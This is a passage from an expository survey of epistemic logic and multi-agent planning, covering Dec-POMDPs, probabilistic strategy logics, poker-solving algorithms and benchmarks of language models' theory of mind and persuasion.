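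Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann developed the theory and software for this kind of planning in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (KR 2021). Their planner shrinks models so that any two that satisfy the same formulas become identical. They explain that this saves memory and also ensures that the policy is uniform. A policy assigns an action to each model, so without this step it might prescribe different actions for two models that represent the same information for the robot but differ in form.

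This work shows that a robot can use an epistemic planner, but not how often the robot reaches its goals or how much the planner contributes. Measuring that would require repeated trials with people, including trials of a robot that does not represent what those people know, and a separate count of failures caused by perception. If the networks miss that someone has left the room, even a correct planner will start from the wrong model.

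## Probability, payoffs and limited reasoning

Standard epistemic logics describe which possibilities an agent can rule out, but not how likely the remaining ones are, how much each outcome is worth, or how much reasoning the agent can manage. Decision theorists and game theorists have methods for all three, and logicians have responded by extending their own systems.

### Degrees of belief

Suppose the coin under the cup is bent and lands heads nine times in ten, and agent a has to name a side without looking. The epistemic model has the same two worlds as for a fair coin, and agent a does not know which side is up. Neither answer is certain to win, so the model gives agent a no reason to prefer one. Adding probabilities to the model supplies a reason to say "heads", which wins nine times in ten.

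Probabilities and payoffs also determine how much information is worth. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, looking first raises agent a's expected reward from 0.9 to 1, so the look is worth 0.1. With a fair coin, a look is worth 0.5. Epistemic logic describes both looks in the same way, as a change from ignorance to knowledge.

The standard probabilistic model of a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by these parts:

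- a finite set of states, including a start state,
- for each agent, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations,
- the probability P(s′ | s, a1, …, am) that the agents' joint action leads from state s to state s′,
- the probability O(o1, …, om | a1, …, am, s′) that the agents then receive these observations,
- a reward R(s, a1, …, am), which the whole team shares.

Each agent's policy maps the sequence of its own observations to an action, so it is a uniform strategy for an agent that remembers what it has seen. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy (one policy per agent) has an expected total reward of at least K over T steps. A joint policy is like a distributed strategy, except that the team has no opponent and the policy has to do well on average rather than succeed every time.

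### Why two agents are harder than one

When T is smaller than the number of states, this problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent and NEXP-complete for two or more. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it for teams, and Bernstein and colleagues expect that any algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

A single agent can summarise everything it has observed in a belief state, the probabilistic counterpart of a knowledge set, which gives the probability of each state of the world. With two agents, the best action for agent a depends on what agent b will do, which in turn depends on observations that a has not seen. A planner therefore has to choose the two policies together, and each policy covers exponentially many sequences of observations.

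The hardness proof uses a puzzle about covering an n × n grid with tiles, where only certain types of tile may be neighbours. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

- The squares are the same, but the agents name different tiles.
- The squares are neighbours, but the tiles may not be.
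- The first agent's square is the top left corner, but it does not name the required tile.

The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. An agent that saw both squares could pick a suitable pair of tiles each time without having a valid tiling. The grid can be exponentially larger than the Dec-POMDP because the environment reveals each square's position one bit at a time and records only how the two squares are related. As in the Turing machine game for teams, the problem is hard because one agent's answers are checked against those of another with different information.

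Finding an optimal joint policy is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for finding a policy whose reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

In a Dec-MDP, the agents' current observations together determine the state, so the team always has distributed knowledge of it. But the planning problem is still NEXP-complete for three or more agents. It becomes NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another agent's observations or part of the state, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011).

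### Probabilities in epistemic logic

Logicians can add probabilities to an epistemic model by giving each agent a probability distribution over worlds, so that formulas can combine probability with knowledge. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) gives an example in which bidder A is deciding whether to bid high and wants to know how likely it is that bidder B knows the item is rare. The formula Pr_A(K_B rare) expresses this likelihood, and its value is the total probability A assigns to the worlds where B knows the item is rare.

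Deciding whether a formula of their logic is valid is PSPACE-complete on models where each world has finitely many successors, so adding probabilities does not raise the complexity above that of ordinary epistemic logic with several agents. The logic also represents actions as fixed relations between worlds and does not use event models.

Probabilistic versions of DEL extend product update itself. In a simple form, the new probability of a world is given by this rule:

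probability of (w, e) is proportional to (probability of w) × (probability that e happens at w)

Suppose that agent a glimpses the bent coin and it looks like tails, but such glimpses are right only four times in five. The weight of heads is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the weight of tails is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of heads is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Agent a should still say "heads". In an ordinary event model, both worlds remain possible after the glimpse, and a is as ignorant as before.

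Probabilities also help with the secret peek. If b assigns even a small probability to the peek, a's announcement "I know it is heads" leaves b with one world of probability 1 instead of no accessible world. But Herzig asked where plausibility rankings come from, and the same question applies to these probabilities.

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) adds a threshold to the coalition operator. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥d F φ means that group A has a strategy that achieves φ with probability at least d, whatever the others do. For example, before the bent coin is tossed, agent a can win with probability 0.9. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking PATL formulas is Delta-2-P-complete for memoryless deterministic strategies, the same as for ordinary ATL. With perfect recall, the problem for the richer logic PATL*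 is undecidable even for a single agent, whereas without probabilities undecidability arises only for teams.

PATL assigns probabilities to what happens next, but treats an agent's uncertainty about the present as a plain set of possibilities. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines both objective and subjective ability for PATL. Subjective ability requires one strategy to reach the threshold from every state that agent a cannot rule out. "Say heads" wins with probability 0 if the coin shows tails, so agent a loses the ability to win with probability 0.9 as soon as the coin lands, although nothing has changed for a. A probabilistic epistemic model avoids this by keeping the 0.9 as a's degree of belief.

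Any such result also depends on the model's probabilities, which are often estimates. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks whether a group has a strategy that still works if every transition probability is off by up to ε. For deterministic strategies with bounded memory, this problem is at most one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

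### Why it can pay to randomise

In a small poker game, two players, a and b, each put 1 into the pot. Player a receives an ace or a king with equal probability and looks at it, while b gets no card. If a checks, a wins the pot with an ace and loses it with a king. If a bets 1 more, b can fold and lose the pot, or call by matching the bet. If b calls, a again wins the pot with an ace and loses it with a king.

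With an ace, a should always bet. The question is how often to bluff, which means betting with a king.

| How often a bluffs | b's best reply to a bet | a's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| never | fold | 0 |
| always | call | 0 |
| one time in three | folding and calling are equally good | 1/3 |

Player a can guarantee an average of no more than 0 with a deterministic strategy, but 1/3 with the randomised one. Player b can hold a to exactly 1/3 by calling two bets in three, so 1/3 is the value of the game. Asking whether a has a winning strategy reveals neither this value nor the difference between good and bad play, because no strategy guarantees that a comes out ahead in a single hand.

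### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Larger games need an algorithm to find such strategies. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times. It works on information sets, which are sets of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. For each information set I and action x, it keeps the average over all rounds of this quantity:

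(probability that the other players and chance lead to I) × (expected gain from always choosing x at I − expected gain from the current strategy at I)

This average is the player's regret for not having chosen x. "Counterfactual" refers to the first factor, which assumes that the player itself was trying to reach I. In the next round, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, or all actions with equal probability if none has positive regret. Because it sets these probabilities once for the whole information set, the resulting strategy is always uniform.

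In the small poker game, suppose a always bets with an ace, and the program starts by making every other choice at random.

1. Against a b who calls half the time, a bluff loses 0.5 on average and a check with a king loses 1. Player a regrets checking, and b regrets folding.
2. Now a always bluffs and b always calls. Each bluff loses 2, so a regrets bluffing.
3. The regrets so far make a bluff one time in four. Since b still calls every time, this is too often.
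4. Now a never bluffs, and b begins to regret calling.

The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach the best ones, in which a bluffs one time in three and b calls two times in three. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of their positive regrets at each information set. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

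They applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has nearly 10^18 game states. Grouping similar hands reduced it to about 1.65 × 10^12. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand, compared with 0.75 against a player who always folds. Opponents in the full game might find weaknesses that don't show up in the simplified one.

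### Public belief states

Chess programs look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. This fails in poker because the value of a position such as "a has bet with a king" depends on how often a bluffs. If a rarely bluffs, b folds and the bet wins, but if a always bluffs, b calls and the bet loses.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the remedy with an imaginary referee. Each of two players has one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how likely it would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee then picks an action using the player's actual card. From the announcement and the action, everyone can work out how likely each player is to hold each card. These 104 probabilities are common knowledge, and together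 with the public events so far, they form a public belief state. The players of the original game are in the same strategic position if each knows the other's policy.

A public belief state resembles an epistemic model after a public action. Both describe what everyone can work out from public events, without revealing any player's private information. But a public action only deletes worlds where its precondition is false, while a public belief state also accounts for how often the player would have acted this way. In the small poker game, the rules allow player a to bet with either card, so the bet deletes no worlds.

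| How often a bluffs | Worlds left after a bet | Probability of an ace in the public belief state |
|---|---|---|
| never | ace, king | 1 |
| one time in three | ace, king | 3/4 |
| always | ace, king | 1/2 |

An event model can capture the first row if the modeller adds the precondition "a has an ace", as with b's cough, but it cannot express the second row.

In two-player zero-sum games, every public belief state has a definite value, so a program can learn to estimate these values and use them to look ahead, as chess programs do. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games and beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

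The method takes too much computation when players have a lot of hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) therefore train one network to choose moves and another to predict the hidden pieces. During play, their program Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the second network, tries out moves against each, and adjusts its strategy. It beat the most successful Stratego player in history by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, and cost a few thousand dollars to train. The same techniques gave the best results so far in Hanabi.

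Search is not always necessary. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores show that such programs play better than people, but they do not give an upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win against them, as a solution to a small game does.

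### Randomising as a team

PATL can express the value of a win-or-lose game as the highest threshold a player can guarantee. But it treats a group as one player, which assumes that all members can use the same random source. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In a coin version of the game, b hides the coin, and the team wins if every member names the right side.

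| Team | Random sources | Chance of winning the team can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| one player | its own | 1/2 |
| two players | separate | 1/4 |
| three players | separate | 1/8 |
| three players | one for each pair | about 0.278 |
| three players | one for all | 1/2 |

A second study, *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* by Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), describes two robots at a guarded door. In each round the guard scans one robot. A scanned robot cannot get through but may try again, and if both try at once they break. With a shared coin, the robots can randomly choose who goes and get through with probability 1. Without one, each can try with a small probability ε per round. They then succeed with probability 1 − ε, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. Deciding whether a team can get arbitrarily close to 1 takes polynomial time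 with shared randomness and is NP-complete without it.

### Agents that know every consequence

Logical omniscience follows from the truth clause for knowledge, because whatever follows from φ is true at every world where φ is true. Logical omniscience can make a model useless for studying security. In such a model, someone who knows the product of two large primes also knows the primes, so encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring appears to hide nothing.

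Probability alone does not solve this, because every logical truth has probability 1. Logan (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, describes a related case where Anne is unsure how a fixed program behaves, perhaps because it is too long to check. She is 60% certain that each of two parts works. A larger program runs one part or the other, depending on the situation. Without further information, she can count on only a 20% chance that the larger program always works, because the two 40% chances of error may not overlap and could add up to 80%. Logan treats the program's behaviour as something that could go either way, even though its code settles it. But the logic still assumes that Anne draws every logical consequence of her beliefs.

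Resource-bounded epistemic logics change the definition of knowledge instead. In awareness logic, which Fagin and Halpern proposed in the 1980s, an agent explicitly knows φ only if φ is true at all the worlds the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of φ. The eavesdropper can then know the product without being aware of the statement that gives its factors. Other logics treat each inference as a step that takes time or memory, so a plan has to allow an agent time to reach a conclusion before acting on it. The modeller also has to specify what each agent is aware of, or which inferences it can make and how much time or memory each one takes.

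### How many levels of reasoning

The second idealisation is that agents can reason about each other to any depth. Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, limit this depth. Each agent has beliefs about the state of the world and the other agents' models of it. A level-0 agent does not model the others as reasoners, a level-1 agent believes the others are at level 0, and so on up to a fixed level. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, this framework plans for one agent at a time, and each agent can have its own rewards.

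The result can depend heavily on the level of reasoning. In the small poker game, suppose player b calls half the time at level 0. Then player a always bluffs at level 1, b always calls at level 2, a never bluffs at level 3, b always folds at level 4, and a always bluffs again at level 5. Each strategy does well against an opponent one level below, but none of the levels guarantees player a more than 0. The approach works best when an agent has evidence about how its opponent reasons.

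A program can also limit how many levels of "I think that you think" it considers and still look for an equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) did this in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Earlier poker programs had to consider every position that common knowledge does not exclude. Two-player Texas hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such positions, but Fog of War chess can have 10^18. Connecting two of them can take at least nine levels of "I think that you think".

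Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of the positions it considers possible and samples a few hundred for closer study. From its search it removes any position s for which this is true:

Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows that s is not the actual position.

Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the method is not always sound, because a removed position could matter to the decision.

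The electronic mail game shows that higher levels can matter, but that ignoring them can help. Fully rational players never coordinate on B, whereas two players who chose B after receiving at least one message would nearly always coordinate on it.

### Where qualitative knowledge is enough

Probabilities are unnecessary when a strategy works in every case. If b hides the coin and a has two guesses, "heads, then tails" wins whatever b's habits are, so a does not have to estimate them. Such a guarantee is also stronger than winning with probability 1. If b may turn the coin between guesses and a can keep guessing without limit, random guessing wins with probability 1, but an endless run of wrong guesses is still possible.

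An eavesdropper can learn a lot about a secret without knowing it. In the solution to the Russian card problem, Eve considers three hands possible for Alice and does not know who holds any card but her own. If the three hands are equally likely, the probability that Alice holds card 0 is 2/3, up from 1/2 before she spoke. Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, gives the example of an attacker who assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 to three values of a sensitive attribute, such as a person's illness. The attacker does not know the value but has learned enough to cause harm.

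The qualitative test is still useful because it does not depend on the attacker's initial probabilities, which a protocol's designer seldom knows. The protocol fails if Eve can deduce a card, whatever she believed beforehand. Even if she cannot, the designer has to check how much her probabilities have changed.

Goals about knowledge are also easy to state in epistemic logic. The reward in a Dec-POMDP depends on states and actions, so a modeller who wants b to learn how the coin lies has to reward something b does, such as naming the right side. The father's goal of keeping his daughter from learning about her present is harder to express this way, since rewarding her wrong guesses would put her on the team and give her a reason to guess badly. In epistemic logic, the goal is a short formula, "the father has the present and his daughter does not know it".

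## Language-model agents tested on knowledge about others

The poker and Hanabi programs described earlier each learn a particular game. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can attempt any task described in words. Researchers have tested whether such models can keep track of what others know and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They have used epistemic logic to compute the answers to test puzzles, check a model's reasoning step by step, and specify goals for agents. The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models had appeared by December 2026, so low scores below do not show that current models have the same weaknesses.

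### Puzzles with computed answers

The Sally-Ann test and its answer may appear many times in a language model's training data. For *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) therefore generated new problems in DEL and translated them into everyday language. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) used similar puzzles to test whether models reason about each case or recognise a familiar type of puzzle and apply its known solution.

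They took the muddy children puzzle and two other classics that share its logic, then wrote four new stories with the same logic. In one, a coach gives each gymnast a list showing which of the others reached the final. They also varied who sees whom. In the symmetric puzzles, each of ten agents sees all the others, and a simple formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children can tell that they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones can tell that they are clean a round later.

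In the asymmetric puzzles, each agent sees only a random selection of the others, and the formula no longer works. Suppose there are three children and the father says that at least two are muddy. Ann sees only Ben, Ben sees only Cal, and Cal sees only Ann, and they all know who sees whom. Ann and Ben are muddy. By the formula, both should know in round 1 that they are muddy, but only Ben does, because he sees that Cal is clean. Ann has to wait for Ben's answer to work out that Cal is clean.

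A solver computes the correct answers by deleting possible worlds after each round. Each model played one of the agents and had to answer in the first round when that agent could know its own status, so "I don't know" was always wrong. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines performance on the "yes" and "no" cases and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Classic story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Classic story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
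|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference to scores on the symmetric puzzles, so the models had not just memorised the classic versions. All four did much worse on the asymmetric puzzles, where the agents had partial views. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on familiar solution patterns. But the asymmetric puzzles also take more steps to solve. With ten agents and "at least eight" announced, the solver starts from 56 worlds and must work out what every agent would know in each, so the lower scores could also come from errors in a long calculation. Letting the models write and run their own solver would help separate the two explanations, but Gabay and colleagues leave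 tests with tools for future work.

The prompt format may also have affected the results, because it required the answer before the explanation. This puts a model that does not reason before responding at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 46% of the symmetric muddy children puzzles, about what guessing "yes" or "no" would achieve. Gabay and colleagues left it and four other low-scoring models out of the main comparison.

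### Checking beliefs step by step

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses DEL to improve the answers of small language models without retraining them. The small model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step.

Each solution is a belief trace, which states the relevant belief after every event of the story. For the question "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", this is Mary's belief about John's belief.

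| Event | Correct entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary and Alice enter the kitchen | none yet |
| John puts the chocolate in the drawer | drawer |
| John leaves | drawer |
| Mary moves the chocolate to the table | drawer |

To train the verifier, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples and had GPT-4o-mini write a trace for each. A DEL simulator treated every sentence as an event model, computed the product update, and checked the nested belief in the result. This showed which steps of each trace were right, without any human labelling. The verifier, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, learned to give each step s a score f(s) between 0 and 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

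Σ [ y_s log f(s) + (1 − y_s) log(1 − f(s)) ]

Here y_s is 1 if step s is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score for step s should be close to y_s.

In the tests, a small model wrote up to 1,024 traces per question. One way to score a trace is to take its lowest step score. The method then adds up the scores of all traces that give the same final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. If three traces end in "table" and score 0.2 each, while one ends in "drawer" and scores 0.9, a majority vote would choose "table", but this method would choose "drawer" because its total is 0.9 and the total for "table" is 0.6. Wu and colleagues found that majority voting did not improve accuracy, even with many traces.

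The method was tested on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions about up to four nested beliefs. The baseline was a single answer without the verifier.

| Model (2025) | Single answer | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% | 87.0% |

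The last row uses a variant that scores traces while the model is still writing them and continues only the best ones. It lowered the 8B model's accuracy on the simplest question (where the object really is) from 96.5% to 80%.

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining step scores and reported the best one, and because the verifier's training stories came from the same generator as Hi-ToM. On a separate set of hand-written stories, Qwen3 4B improved less, from 84.4% to 89.4%.

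The correct answers also depend on the benchmark's own conventions. In the worked example given to the models, Liam publicly claims that the celery has moved, but the rules leave all third-order beliefs unchanged. A public announcement in DEL would affect beliefs at every depth.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reported higher scores with newer models and no verifier. Its method resembles the planner that computes beliefs from what agents see. To find out what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks, it first reconstructs the story as Elizabeth experienced it, then reconstructs Isabella's experience from that version. The language model judges who observes each event, and ordinary code updates most of the facts. On 400 Hi-ToM questions, GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with step-by-step reasoning alone and 100% with this method, which used about eleven times as much text per question.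 Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.25% to 98.5%.

The method worked less well on FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave. GPT-5.4's score rose from 88% to 97.5%. Many of the remaining errors across models came from misjudging who had heard what, such as assuming that a latecomer knew what the others had said earlier. This corresponds to choosing the wrong event model in DEL.

### Tasks with goals about knowledge

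The benchmark *EnactToM* (May 2026) uses epistemic logic to specify what agents should achieve. It has 300 tasks in a simulated house, most of them for three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, can send only a few messages, and knows things that the others do not. A goal combines physical conditions with conditions on what agents know, as in "the bowl is on the table, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this".

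The compilation described earlier, which checks that each task has a solution, uses a simplified model of communication. In the plan for this goal, agent 1 sends one message saying that the bowl is on the table and another saying that it knows this, whereas in DEL an honest first message would convey both. The developers also ran each task with all private information revealed and discarded the tasks that the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable.

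The final score counts only the physical conditions. The knowledge conditions become questions that the agents answer at the end, such as what another agent believes about the fridge. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Model | Standard tasks | Standard questions | Hard tasks | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
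| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

No model completed any hard task in all three runs. The developers conclude that models can often report what their partners know but cannot reliably act on it. The results for the standard tasks do not fit this conclusion well, because both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The developers built the hard set to be difficult for current models by giving the task-writing program mostly examples that models had failed. This selection explains at least part of the low task scores.

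The developers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordination. In one task, agent 0 alone knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on, but worked on other things for 15 turns before telling anyone. By then agent 1 had guessed and sent agent 2 to the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the partner who was supposed to know that it was open.

### Acting to change beliefs

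*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) makes a more direct comparison between acting and answering questions. In its reversed Sally-Ann test, the model has to give Sally the false belief, for example by sending her out of the room and then moving the marble. The tasks are small epistemic planning problems with goals of depth 1 or 2. Each has a matching set of questions about a story in which the goal has already been achieved. The table shows how many of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs each model passed.

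| Model | Acting | Answering | Acting but not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 | 338 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 355 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 | 356 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 | 370 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 32 | 0 |

Four of these models did worse at acting, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its success varied more with the setting of the story. The task leaves out some difficulties of real interaction, since the characters go wherever the model sends them.

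In conversation, an agent may first have to find out what the other person knows. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target is a simple program that lacks four of the nine relevant facts. It chooses that proposal if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but a different one if it learns all four missing facts.

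In one condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, so a fixed plan of one message is enough. In the other, this information is hidden, and the persuader needs a policy that begins with questions. In the first condition, o1-preview won 78% of games and humans won 22%. In the second, humans won 29%, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% benchmark for chance.

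A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern for o3, which won 65% of games with the information revealed and 6% with it hidden. With the information hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than humans did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

The result changed when people played the target. With the information hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. People may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, so a persuader can succeed without working out what the target knows. Moore and colleagues therefore argue that success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind. They acknowledge that o3's failure with the program could have other causes, such as weak multi-step planning or a poor fit with an uncooperative partner.

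A game from July 2026 needs no conversation at all. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four. Each copy had a profession. For a baker and a sailor, the list might be "oven", "mast", "salt" and "house". The expected choice depends on who knows what, and this is common knowledge:

- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "salt", which relates to both.
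- If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should choose "mast", because the sailor has no reason to think of ovens.
- If neither knows, they should choose "house", which relates to neither.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases, but it struggled in the third unless prompted to consider the other player's identity and knowledge. Most of the other 13 models made the expected choice only 20–30% of the time in the second case. These figures come from ten word lists that Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated. The third case also depends partly on convention, as Hanabi does, because a player can't work out which word to choose just from knowing that neither player has any information.

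### Learning to update beliefs

The methods above rely on a simulator, a set of rules or a prompt to keep beliefs accurate. *EpiAgent* (October 2026) uses self-play to train a language model to update its own beliefs. On each turn, the model guesses the opponent's private information, then chooses an action based on that guess. This information is mainly the style of play that the game assigns to each player, such as a tendency to bet aggressively.

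The model never learns during training whether its guess was right. Instead, the guess earns this reward:

log P(next observation | history, own action, own private information, guess)

For example, if the opponent then bets with a weak hand, the guess "aggressive" gets a higher reward than "cautious", provided that the model assigns a higher probability to such a bet from an aggressive player. Training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the actions. The reward for actions is the game's payoff plus a bonus for variety.

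The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B in a bargaining game and a simplified form of poker. The main baseline was the same model trained by self-play without a separate belief stage. Excluding games with illegal moves, *EpiAgent* averaged 0.092 in bargaining and 0.042 in poker, compared with 0.041 and −0.026 for the baseline. A version that made guesses but was not trained to make them also did worse than the full version in both games.

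To check that the guesses affected play, the researchers replaced them during games against a fixed opponent. These are the average payoffs for one of the two seats:

| Belief about the opponent | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| the agent's own guess | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| the truth | 0.197 | 0.232 |

The agent got most of the benefit of knowing the opponent's private information by guessing it. Its guesses did not cover what the opponent believed about the agent, so *EpiAgent* has not shown that this kind of training works for nested beliefs. The other players in its tests were also language models of the same size, so the results do not show how it would do against a near-optimal strategy, which counterfactual regret minimisation can compute for small poker games.
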